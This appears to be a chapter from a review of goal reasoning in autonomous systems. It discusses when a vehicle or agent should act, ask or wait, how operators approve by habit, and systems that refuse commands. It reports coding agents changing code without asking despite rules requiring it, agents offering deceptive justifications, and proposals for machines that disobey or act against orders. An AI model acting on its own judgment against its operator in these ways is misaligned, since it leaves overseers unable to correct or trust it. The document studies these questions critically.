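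A large language model is a newer option for formulating goals. A designer can give it the operator's order, a description of the discrepancy and a list of permitted goals to choose from. Nobody then has to write a rule or provide an example for a burning fuel depot, and the model can take account of a purpose that the operator stated only in words. However, a reviewer has no rule whose conditions they can check. If the model chooses badly, adding a sentence to its instructions may correct that case, but the effect on other cases is harder to predict than with a ripple-down exception. Ordinary software can still reject a goal that isn't on the permitted list.

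### A supervisor's partly stated preferences

Teaching rules takes time, so an operator may find it easier to say what matters to her. Floyd, Roberts and Aha, in *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent*, designed a program that works from such statements even when they are incomplete. It normally treats the operator's goals as hard, so a valid plan must achieve them. Goals it generates itself are soft, so a plan may leave them out.

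The program estimates the value of a soft goal with a simple sum:

utility = C₁f₁p₁ + … + Cₙfₙpₙ.

Each *f* records whether the goal is likely to help (1), harm (−1) or not affect (0) something the supervisor may care about, such as time or safety. Each *p* is the importance the supervisor has given it, and each *C* is a constant. For a preference the supervisor hasn't stated, the designer can leave out the term or use a fixed value.

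Suppose one of the survey vehicles passes a suspicious building on the way to the airport. In Floyd and colleagues' scheme, investigating one takes time but helps collect information and assist people. The operator has given time an importance of 0.9 and information 0.5. She hasn't mentioned assistance, but would rate it 0.8. If every constant is 1 and the program leaves out the missing term, the utility is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, and the vehicle drives past. With her full preferences, the utility would be 0.4, and the vehicle would consider stopping. Leaving out the term assumes that the operator doesn't care about anything she hasn't mentioned, which may be wrong.

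The program chooses its soft goals while it plans rather than beforehand, so it can include a minor goal on the way to an important one and leave out a valuable goal that would take too many resources to reach.

Floyd and colleagues compared this design with three simpler ones in a simulated grid world, in 25 experiments of 1,000 trials each. The simulated supervisor revealed, on average, half of its preferences, and only as low, medium or high. The combined design averaged 30,693 points per experiment. A version that chose high-value goals before planning averaged 4,136, one that tried to achieve every goal averaged 2,375, and one that pursued only the supervisor's original goal averaged −3,442.

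The last figure looks worse than it is because the score gave points only for soft goals and subtracted a penalty for every action. A vehicle that did exactly what the supervisor ordered and nothing else had to finish below zero. The true utilities also followed the same formula as the program's estimates, but used the supervisor's real preferences instead of the stated ones. The experiment therefore shows that the program performs well with missing numbers when its model of human preferences has the right form, but real operators may want things that don't fit into a weighted sum.

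### General motives and the operator's authority

Some designers go further and give the system motives of its own. Coddington, in *Motivations for MADbot*, describes a robot that generates goals when its underlying drives change, with a Mars rover as the example. M-ARTUE, a later version of ARTUE, has three motives that its designers meant to work in any setting:

- The *social* motive favours goals from the operator or teammates. Its urgency rises as time passes without the agent achieving any of the operator's goals.
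- The *opportunity* motive favours saving resources and keeping options open. Its urgency rises as resources run down or fewer actions remain available.
- The *exploration* motive favours states the agent has not visited. Its urgency starts high and falls with time.

For each possible goal, M-ARTUE makes a plan and rates how well the plan would serve each motive. It calls this rating the fitness. The score of a goal *g* is the sum, over all motives *m*, of urgency times fitness:

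score(g) = Σₘ uₘ(s) · fₘ(X_g),

where *s* is the current state and X_g is the sequence of states that the agent expects to pass through on the way to *g*. M-ARTUE pursues the goal with the highest score. In a simulated Mars setting with up to three rovers, it did about as well as ARTUE without any hand-written rules for choosing goals.

Suppose a survey vehicle uses this formula when its battery is low. The urgencies are 0.2 for the social motive, 0.9 for opportunity and 0.3 for exploration.

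| Goal | Social (0.2) | Opportunity (0.9) | Exploration (0.3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the airport, as ordered | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.47 |
| Recharge | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84 |

The vehicle goes to recharge. The operator may well agree, since a flat battery would end the survey too. But her order is one of three considerations in the formula, even though the survey has the highest possible social fitness. If the other urgencies stay the same, the vehicle chooses the survey only when social urgency exceeds 0.57.

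The result is harder to defend at the start of a mission, when the battery is full and exploration urgency is highest. With urgencies of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the airport survey scores 0.49. A trip to an unmapped valley, with fitness values of 0, 0.1 and 1, scores 0.91, so the vehicle would set off for the valley just after receiving its orders.

Raising the weight of the social motive makes this less likely, but other motives could still outweigh the order. If the operator's authority is meant to be binding, it has to come from outside the weighted sum of motives. One way is to treat her goals as hard, as Floyd and colleagues do, and let the motives choose only among optional goals. Another is to consult the motives only when no order is active.

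A vehicle that gives its operator's goals absolute priority and ignores every threat to itself may not survive to finish the job. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022), in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*, rank goals that respond to a crisis first, then self-preservation, then the tasks the agent was given. The program estimates whether an anomaly threatens the agent's goals or its physical condition, and whether it is likely to recur. If any of these estimates is high and resources are sufficient, a new goal takes precedence. When remoras (fish that attach themselves to larger bodies) cling to a simulated underwater vehicle, it glides backwards to shake them off and then finishes its survey. When it meets a harmless blockade, it picks another area.

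The experiments covered 300 simulated marine surveys and a tower-building simulation, with 2,000 trials for each type of agent. The score counted only the original tasks completed before a deadline. Agents that used the procedure completed more of them than agents that ignored anomalies or chose their response at random. Ranking the operator's tasks last can therefore get more of them done, provided the emergencies are real and the vehicle returns to work afterwards. The experiments tested the whole procedure, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the ranking.

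NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite selected goals onboard. Kondrakunta and colleagues cite its software as an example of one goal's outcome triggering another. An image showing volcanic activity, for example, could lead the satellite to schedule a second look at the same site. They add that space missions often have more goals than they can accommodate, so an observation requested by the satellite may displace one requested by a scientist on the ground. Ranking both kinds of request on a single priority scale makes this competition explicit. Ground staff can then give an observation a rank that no onboard request can reach, or accept that the satellite may replace it with something better.

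### Changing a goal by degrees

A system can sometimes modify a goal instead of keeping or replacing it. Cox describes *goal transformations*, operations that turn one goal into another. In the simplest useful case, the new goal is a weaker version of the old one. For example, if debris blocks the terminal, "survey the airport" might become "survey the runways".

In the notation from the first section, suppose the goal *g* contains the facts "runways surveyed", "terminal surveyed" and "fuel depot surveyed", and the weaker goal *g′* contains only the first. Every state that satisfies *g* also satisfies *g′*, so S_g lies inside S_g′, and *g′* is easier to reach. Whether *g′* is still worth reaching depends on why the operator wanted the survey. If she needs to know whether relief flights can land, the runways may be enough. If she is looking for a missing person last seen in the terminal, *g′*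 is almost worthless.

Cox's group tested the idea with a simulated builder that stacked blocks into towers. Mortar made a tower sturdier and earned extra points, but the supply was limited. The group ran 260 trials with different numbers of goals and amounts of mortar. When there was enough mortar, the builder did equally well whether or not it could transform its goals. When mortar was scarce, a builder with fixed goals could score nothing, while one that could settle for towers without mortar still earned points. The researchers had decided in advance that a tower without mortar was worth something, but in the airport survey only the operator can say what a partial result is worth.

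The system may also apply several transformations in a row, which Aha writes as δₙ(…δ₂(δ₁(g))…) = g′. After the terminal becomes inaccessible, a low battery might reduce "survey the runways" to "survey the main runway", and smoke might reduce that to "survey the western half of the main runway". Each new goal is close to the one before it, but if each change preserves three quarters of the area, four changes leave less than a third of the original. The system would report that it had achieved its goal after surveying the western half, even though an aircraft can't land there if the eastern half is full of craters.

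This happens when the software compares each new goal only with the one before it. A designer can instead have it compare every proposed goal with the operator's original order, and set a limit on the total change. That requires keeping the original order in the goal's record, preferably with its purpose. Recording that the survey is for relief flights gives the system a reason to reject the half-runway version, which it would not have if the record listed only the area to be covered.

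Where in the software the change takes place also matters. A programmer can write transformations into the planner's methods, so that the planner switches to building a plain tower as soon as it detects that there isn't enough mortar. This is efficient, but the goal record may still show the original goal. Alternatively, a supervising layer can wait for the planner to fail, change the goal explicitly and have the planner try again. This takes more computation, but the system can log and report the goal change.

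### Trials at sea and in simulated air combat

Aha's group tested its underwater vehicle first in simulation and then in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle responded correctly to the intruding vessel in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water. In the water, it retreated from a hostile vessel in three trials and carried on past a neutral one in the other three.

The six trials used a real vehicle and onboard processor in real water, but the intruder and the sonar signals were simulated. The trials therefore show that the software could respond to a discrepancy by choosing a new goal and changing course on modest hardware, but not that the vehicle could pick out hostile sonar from real underwater noise. The sea was calm and the missions were short, so the vehicle's position estimates hardly drifted and the generous tolerances were barely tested. How strongly six successes support a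 claim of reliability is a separate question of test design.

The Tactical Battle Manager's test was more varied, though only in simulation. Two teams of four aircraft fought until one side had lost all its aircraft or 20 minutes had passed. The researchers generated 100 starting layouts and played each one twice with the sides switched, for 200 trials. Against a scripted program that former fighter pilots helped design, the Tactical Battle Manager won 165 and lost 5, with 30 undecided. Against a version of itself with every key component simplified, it won 127 and lost 50.

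The two programs in the first result differed in many ways besides the ability to change goals, so the result doesn't show how much that ability contributed. The simplified version also beat the scripted program, by 133 wins to 23, so much of the advantage didn't depend on the more sophisticated components. The simplified version still had a working goal manager, which chose the nearest enemy as its target. The study therefore compared better and worse ways of choosing goals, without including a version that was otherwise the same but had to keep its original goal.

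With all seven detectors, the program changed its goals about five times as often as it did when it could detect only incoming missiles. The most common triggers were violated expectations, followed by better targets and then by enemies moving into a flanking position. More frequent changes may help the program win simulated battles, but they also give a human flight leader more to keep track of.

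Fighter pilots tried the program in a simulator, each leading one to three aircraft that it controlled. They reported that it reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions, and they were generally positive about it. Aha gives no figures for these judgements, and the pilots were rating the whole program, including its flying and tactics. Their approval is a reason to continue the work, but it is little evidence of whether they noticed or agreed with particular goal changes.

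### Doing without a separate goal-choosing step

McKenney and Ruml doubt that a system needs goal-driven autonomy at all. The 2010 ARTUE study claimed that each of the program's components was necessary because removing one lowered performance. McKenney and Ruml reply that an engine also stops when its carburettor is removed, although fuel-injected engines run well without one. In their view, a good planner can do the whole job if the designer assigns a penalty to every bad outcome and tells the planner to minimise the total.

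The planner uses hindsight optimisation. It generates a set of possible worlds that fit what the agent has seen so far. For each possible next action, it finds the lowest-cost way to continue in each world, then averages those costs. The agent takes the action with the lowest average and repeats the process after the next observation.

They tested the planner in a simple naval game in which a ship protects four cargo vessels from up to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The penalty was 1 point for moving, 40 for losing the ship and 80 for losing a cargo vessel. Over 200 random layouts, the planner had a lower average penalty than ships that stayed still, moved at random, followed a fixed patrol or went to the aid of cargo vessels under attack. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The ship began to patrol without being given that goal, because patrolling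 kept the expected losses down.

This is good evidence that behaviour that looks like goal change can come from planning alone. The planner wasn't tested against ARTUE, so the result doesn't show that it is better. The game was also small enough for the ship to have unlimited time to plan each move. A planner that averages over many possible worlds may perform poorly with a larger map and many radio reports.

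The choice between the two designs also affects what the operator can inspect and correct. In goal-driven autonomy, she can see that the vehicle has dropped the airport survey and find the rule or score responsible. A cost-minimising planner has one permanent goal, so there is no point at which it drops the survey. The vehicle drives to the office building because that plan has the lowest total cost, and to get it back to the airport she would have to know which cost to raise and by how much.

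## When to act, when to ask and when to wait

On the way to the airport, one of the survey vehicles passes the nearer office building, and its thermal camera picks up what may be people trapped inside. Its software ranks searching the building above surveying the airport, and the operator's orders don't forbid the change. She might welcome it, or she might know that a rescue crew is already in the building or that relief flights are waiting for news of the runway. The Goal Lifecycle has no step for consulting her, so the designer has to decide what the vehicle does next. The four main options differ most in what happens if she doesn't respond.

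| Option | What the vehicle does | If the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Changes its goal at once and tells her | The new goal stands |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the change, waits a set time, then makes it | It changes its goal |
| Ask first | Proposes the change and waits for an answer | It keeps the old goal |
| Do nothing | Carries on to the airport | She may never learn there was a choice |

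### The price of a question

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treats the choice as a bet on what the user wants. His program, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each option has two possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she wants it, judged from the email, the expected utility of an option is

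EU(option) = p · (its value if wanted) + (1 − p) · (its value if unwanted).

The program works this out for acting, asking and doing nothing, and picks the option with the highest result.

For the survey vehicle, let *p* be the probability that the operator wants the change. As invented values, a wanted change is worth 10, an unwanted one costs 30, no change is worth 0 and a question costs 1. If the operator always answers, and answers correctly, the three options are worth:

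- Act: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
- Ask: 10p − 1, because the vehicle changes its goal only if she says yes, but pays for the question either way
- Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 1 > 0, which means *p* is above 0.1. Acting is better than asking when 40*p* − 30 > 10*p* − 1, which means *p* is above about 0.97. Between those two values, the vehicle should ask. If it has no way to ask, it should act when 40*p* − 30 > 0, which means *p* is above 0.75. When *p* is 0.75, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0, and asking is worth 6.5.

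Now suppose the vehicle has to stop while it waits, and the delay lowers the value of asking by a further 6. Asking is then worth 10p − 7, which is better than doing nothing only when p is above 0.70. Acting is better than asking once 30p > 23, or when p is above about 0.77. Asking is therefore the best option only between those two values, whereas without the delay it was best over most of the scale. If the question and the delay together lower its value by more than 7.5, asking is never the best option.

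The vehicle can often avoid stopping to wait for an answer by asking early. If the road to the building branches off two kilometres ahead, it can send the question and keep driving, and it loses no time unless it reaches the junction before the answer arrives. Its camera may also get a better view in the meantime, which would change *p*. For LookOut, Horvitz measured how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, so he had LookOut wait longer before making an offer on those.

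The values also depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that inaction does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. The penalty for a mistake should also be larger if nobody can undo it. If the penalty for an unwanted change is 300 instead of 30, and the penalty for asking is still 1, the vehicle should ask unless *p* exceeds 0.997.

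The weak point of the formula is *p*, because the machine has to estimate it. A vehicle that estimates *p* at 0.98 when the true value is 0.8 will act without asking and gain 2 on average, when it would have gained 7 by asking. LookOut learned its estimates from about 1,000 emails already sorted into relevant and irrelevant. Nobody has 1,000 examples of disaster operators accepting or refusing a change of goal, so a designer has good reason to set the threshold for acting higher than the formula suggests.

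The same numbers can be used to choose between asking first and acting unless vetoed. If the operator reads the message in time, both lead to the same result, since she approves a good change or stops a bad one. If she misses it, the vehicle that asked carries on to the airport, for a value of 0, while the vehicle that announced its plan goes to the building, for a value of 40*p* − 30. Silence should therefore count as consent only when *p* is above 0.75, however often she misses messages. If an unwanted change has a value of −300 instead of −30, that threshold rises to about 0.97.

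Sometimes a smaller action avoids the choice. Horvitz recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. The vehicle could likewise film the building for a minute, send the pictures to the operator and drive on.

### When nobody answers

If a user ignored LookOut's question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Little was lost, because she could still open the calendar herself. Giving up on a question is harder when other people are waiting for the answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe this problem in Electric Elves, an office system that their research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each member had a software assistant named Friday. If its user seemed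 likely to be late for a meeting, Friday could warn the other assistants, postpone the meeting or cancel it.

The first version learned from examples which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. Meetings went better, but Scerri and colleagues report four dramatic failures once the system was running around the clock:

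- Friday cancelled a meeting between Tambe and the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

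Two of the four mistakes came directly from the time-out, which left a high-stakes decision to a program that was bad at making it. The 50 postponements were a different kind of mistake. Each followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else and the number of earlier delays.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that can pass a decision back and forth. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the team's arrangements to gain time. H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". ADAH means that the agent tries to decide, postpones the activity if it can't, tries again, and finally asks the human. The program compares strategies by their expected utility, which depends on how good each party's decision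 is likely to be, how likely each is to respond by a given time, how much waiting harms the team, and how much the team loses by changing its arrangements to gain time.

Suppose the second survey vehicle is waiting at the airport for the first, and *p* is 0.8. If the first vehicle decides alone (A), it changes its goal, for an expected value of 40 × 0.8 − 30 = 2. An answer from the operator would be worth 10 × 0.8 = 8, before costs. A question costs 1, five minutes of waiting cost another 1, and there is an even chance that she answers in that time. Counting the full wait in every case, H(5)A is worth

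0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 3.

The vehicle could also buy time by telling the second vehicle to start the survey without it. Say this costs 1, makes another ten minutes of waiting free, and gives the operator an 80 per cent chance of answering if she hasn't already. From that point on, the strategy is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 5.8. The whole sequence, H(5)DH(10)A, is worth

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5.8 − 2 = 4.9.

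The final A means that the vehicle decides alone whether to make the change. If *p* were 0.6, a vehicle deciding alone would carry on to the airport.

Scerri and colleagues say that the new version made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions over several months, but they were judging a system that they had designed and used themselves, in an office where the worst outcome was a wasted hour. In their simulations, the agent acted alone more often when the penalty for buying time was very low or very high than when it was in between, a pattern that would be easy to miss when setting the penalties by hand. Some users wanted firmer guarantees than a calculation could offer, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require that particular decisions always come to them. The survey operator could likewise require that no vehicle leave the airport without checking with her,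 whatever the value of *p*.

### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers have studied a similar choice between management by consent and management by exception. Under consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, while under exception it can start by itself and the pilot steps in if something is wrong. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, the pilots strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as their reason. They moved towards exception when time was short, when their workload was high or when the task was not critical. This fits the calculation above, since time pressure and workload make a question harder to deal with and low criticality makes a mistake less harmful. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point.

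Pilots may prefer management by consent, but it only helps if they can judge what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied when and why it fails. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents and tested whether the type of conflict, the time pressure and the design of the display affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about the machine's proposed goals and actions. The survey operator has the same difficulty if her screen shows only "Divert to office building? Yes/No". She can't give informed consent unless she can also see the thermal image and what will happen to the airport survey.

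Management by exception has a different problem, which is deciding when to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), examined a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and air traffic controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. They taught the system's rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, then gave them a series of imagined incidents to resolve together. The controllers found early intervention appealing, but it was hard to justify because it reduced the flow of traffic, and hard to carry out with their workload. Intervening late was just as difficult. The exercise gives a practical reason to doubt that a right to veto is the same as control, though it doesn't measure how often controllers would get the timing wrong.

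The survey operator could face a similar dilemma if the vehicle announces that it will leave for the building in two minutes. If she vetoes at once, she may stop a rescue on the basis of one blurred image. If she waits for a clearer one, the vehicle may have left its route, and sending it back will use up the time she was trying to save. A veto is easier to use if the vehicle can easily reverse the change for some time after making it. Acting unless vetoed is therefore better suited to changing the order of two surveys than to abandoning one.

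### Questions from language-model agents

Many times an hour, a language-model agent must choose whether to act, ask or wait. Recent studies give some idea of how much its questions help. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which a lead program, the Orchestrator, plans a task and assigns each step to a specialised agent or to the user. The Orchestrator is instructed to ask the user for help only after the other agents have failed. The researchers tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and code.

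Working alone, the system completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks. With a user who had extra information about each task, it completed 51.9 per cent, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks, about once in each. With a user who had no extra information but ran on a more capable model, it completed 42.6 per cent and asked for help in 4.3 per cent.

Both "users" were language models, and they did much more than answer occasional questions. They commented on the agent's plan before it started work. If the agent produced no final answer, the user supplied one, and the better-informed user did so in 18 per cent of tasks. That user's extra information included a human-written plan for solving the task, and it accidentally revealed the answer in up to 6 per cent of cases. The experiment is good evidence that a knowledgeable partner improves the results with a modest number of interruptions,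 but it does not show that the questions alone produced a gain of more than 20 percentage points.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. The participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change of plan they had just requested. Several wanted the system to ask more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get them all at once. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action. The survey operator might want one too, such as "search the building, but send the other vehicle".

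Whether the system needs approval for an action depends partly on whether the action can be undone. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling a page never does. For cases in between, such as clicking a button, another language model determines whether approval is needed. This is a rough version of the expected-utility rule that uses the harm a mistake would do in place of the full calculation.

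Much larger studies come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concern its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

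Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or, in the pilots' terms, from consent to exception. The data fit that interpretation but don't establish it. The averages don't show whether the people who stopped approving actions are the same people who interrupt. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and that some of the change could be people turning off a default approval setting they never liked. It also notes that programmers can test their results before releasing them, which makes supervision easier than in many other fields.

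The agent also stopped itself to ask, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to get approval before an action. Of people's interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and only 5 per cent were goal updates, in which people changed what they wanted. However, Claude classified the reasons, and the agent may ask more often on hard tasks without asking at the right moments.

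A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 sessions to see who made which decisions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. This split is close to the one between goals and plans, and most users seem to keep the goals for themselves. But the agent made the other 30 per cent or so of the planning decisions, and an agent that decides what counts as finished can change a goal without anyone mentioning it.

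Agents don't reliably ask when an instruction leaves a decision open. In a small informal test, *The tests passed the patch still guessed*, coding agents received a feature request that didn't say how widely the change should apply. The rules required them to ask, but they did so in only five of nine runs and changed the code without asking in the other four. All four changes passed every software test, so an operator who looked only at the test results would not have known that the agent had made a decision for her. When the request did say how widely the change should apply, the agents did what was required in all 12 runs. Nine runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the comparison suggests that a clearer request can prevent some of these guesses.

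### Approval by habit

The calculation so far leaves out the risk that people who receive many requests will start to approve them without reading. Asking then takes time without preventing mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading the requests, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved them too.

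In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission request partway through a programming session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

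Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not protecting their own code. But low stakes hardly explain the decline within sessions, since the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end. Users' settings also suggest that manual approval often gets little attention, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

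The effect on the survey vehicle's decision is large. Suppose the operator approves every change she wants, but rejects only a fraction *r* of those she doesn't. Asking is then worth

10p − 30(1 − r)(1 − p) − 1.

If *r* is 1, the earlier result holds, and asking is best from 0.1 to about 0.97. If *r* is 0.136, as in the experiment, asking is best only between about 0.749 and 0.755, and even there it gains almost nothing. If *r* is 0.05, asking is never best. With these invented costs, asking breaks even when the operator catches about 13 per cent of bad proposals. A real operator may do much better with a few important questions, but the designer needs to measure *r* rather than assume it is 1.

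Because of operator fatigue, a system deciding whether to ask a question should also consider its effect on later ones. A question about which side of the road to use may take her two seconds to answer, yet make her less likely to read the next one, about abandoning the airport. An operator with a queue of questions from a whole fleet would tire sooner.

One remedy is to stop asking about individual actions that software can check. Anthropic's classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. But such a classifier is poorly suited to deciding whether the operator would rather have the airport surveyed or the office building searched, because both are harmless and within the vehicle's permitted area. It can handle routine approvals so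 that she has more attention for changes of goal.

There is some evidence that people give larger proposals more thought. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or more a matter of taste, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. But the figures show that users don't approve everything an agent proposes, and they favour asking the survey operator one question about where the vehicle should go over twenty about how it should get there.

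## When the operator's command and the system's judgement disagree

Suppose the vehicle sends the operator a question about the office building and the operator replies, "Carry on to the airport," but the software still ranks searching the building higher. According to Aha, most goal-reasoning systems obey the operator's commands and consider other objectives only in a fully autonomous mode, for instance when nobody can reach the operator. Even then, they have to stay within the operator's intent. Under this rule, the vehicle drives to the airport.

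That is a sensible result here, because the operator has just considered the question and answered it. Other commands are harder to handle.

### Commands that the usual rule leaves open

An order may be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the operator tells one of two vehicles to search the terminal for a missing official, but a radio fault delays the message by 40 minutes, and the other vehicle finds him in the meantime. When the order arrives, the first vehicle has a clear command from an operator it can reach, but no good reason to carry it out.

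Two people may also give incompatible orders. In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues describe a robot that can't obey both its supervisor, who has told it to map an area, and a teammate, who asks it to help move an obstacle.

A new command can also conflict with an earlier constraint. The operator has told the vehicles to keep off the runway. Later she tells one of them to take the quickest route to the terminal, which crosses the runway. She may have decided that the runway is now safe, or she may have forgotten the constraint.

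A designer can settle many such cases in advance with precedence rules. One possible set is:

- Rank orders by when the operator sent them, not by when they arrived.
- Give one named person the final say over each goal, and treat other people's orders about it as requests.
- Let a new order replace an old one only where the two conflict.
- Keep every constraint in force until someone with authority over it lifts it by name.
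- Rank goals that the system formulates itself below the operator's, apart from emergencies she has agreed in advance.

Under these rules, the vehicle would drive round the runway, which wastes a few minutes if the operator meant to lift the ban. But a system can't use precedence rules to tell whether an order is mistaken. In another of Dannenhauer and colleagues' examples, a robot and a person are carrying a box through a warehouse when the robot detects a dangerous obstacle behind the person. The person is present and the order is clear, but she would not want the robot to keep walking.

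### The case for systems that can refuse

Aha argues that some systems should be able to object to a command or reject it while the operator is available. His group calls them rebel agents, though most of the behaviour the term covers is less dramatic than the name suggests, such as mild protest. In *The AI Rebellion* (2017), Aha and Coman argue that protest, objection and rejection can support ethics and safety in machines as they do in people.

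Dannenhauer and colleagues list six reasons for rejecting a goal: the system has better information, it has orders from two people, the goal conflicts with its ethical rules, the goal is unachievable, the goal violates a wider limit on the task, or the only way to reach it has become dangerous. Some of these reasons challenge the operator more than others. A vehicle that refuses a trip to the airport because its battery is too low is only reporting a fact, but one that refuses on ethical grounds is applying a standard the operator may not share.

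Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a mechanism that lets a robot reject commands. The robot accepts a command only if five conditions hold. It must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be able to do it now, given its other goals. The person must also have a role that obliges the robot to obey, and the action must not break any rule of conduct. If a condition fails, the robot gives that as its reason for refusing. In one demonstration, a small robot on a table refused to walk over the edge until the person promised to catch it.

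The condition about roles matters in public places. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that it isn't realistic to expect robots to obey every human they meet. For example, a passer-by at the airport shouldn't be able to send a survey vehicle home.

However, Dannenhauer and colleagues note that the five conditions include no measure of cost or risk. The order to survey the airport might meet all of them even if taking the only open road would use up the day's fuel. The operator would probably want to know that before the vehicle set off.

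Mirsky (2025) argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that most AI systems built for teamwork follow instructions rigidly, even when this is counterproductive or unsafe. She proposes a scale of agency levels, considers how disobedience might look at each, and suggests initial boundaries for research. The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide-dog training, in which a dog learns to refuse a command to step into traffic. The dog refuses one dangerous step, but it doesn't choose a new destination for its owner. A survey vehicle that stops at the edge of a crater behaves in much the same way, but one that leaves for the office building assumes far more authority than the dog does.

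### Objecting, declining and acting against a command

A system *objects* when it gives the operator a reason to reconsider but will carry out the command if she confirms it. It *declines* when it refuses the command and doesn't put another goal in its place. It *acts against* the command when it pursues a goal she has rejected, or prevents her from stopping it.

Objecting is the easiest response to justify because it leaves the decision with the operator, but frequent objections can tire her just as frequent requests for approval do. An objection can also mislead her. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses systems that can produce narratives to justify their rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". A system that is good at arguing for its preferred goal could talk an operator out of a correct decision.

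Declining a command can do harm, even though the machine does nothing new. If the operator orders a vehicle out of an ambulance's path and the vehicle declines because its map shows soft ground ahead, the ambulance has to wait. Anyone who can feed the vehicle false information may also be able to stop it from working. But a refusal is easy to notice, and the operator can send someone else.

Acting against a command is the hardest response to defend. In an example from Dannenhauer and colleagues, a delivery drone comes across a serious car crash, abandons its package and airlifts the driver to hospital, which leaves it with too little fuel to make the delivery. They acknowledge that current drones may not be able to do this. The choice seems obviously right, but the example assumes that the drone has judged the injuries correctly and can move the driver safely. If moving him would make a spinal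 injury worse, an operator or a paramedic might have known that. The operator in the example also can't communicate with the drone in time, so the drone isn't defying anyone who knows about the crash.

In another example, the drone flies round a lake because it rates flying over water as dangerous, but the operator expected it to fly straight across. The drone has no information about her expectation, so it can't detect that its route differs, and neither side can object while the disagreement goes unnoticed.

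Once the operator knows that the system can reject her goals, she may suspect rebellion whenever it does something unexpected, even if it is only avoiding a fire. Aha expects that rebelling could increase or reduce her trust. An objection that prevents an accident might increase it, and a refusal based on a faulty sensor would probably reduce it.

### The off-switch game

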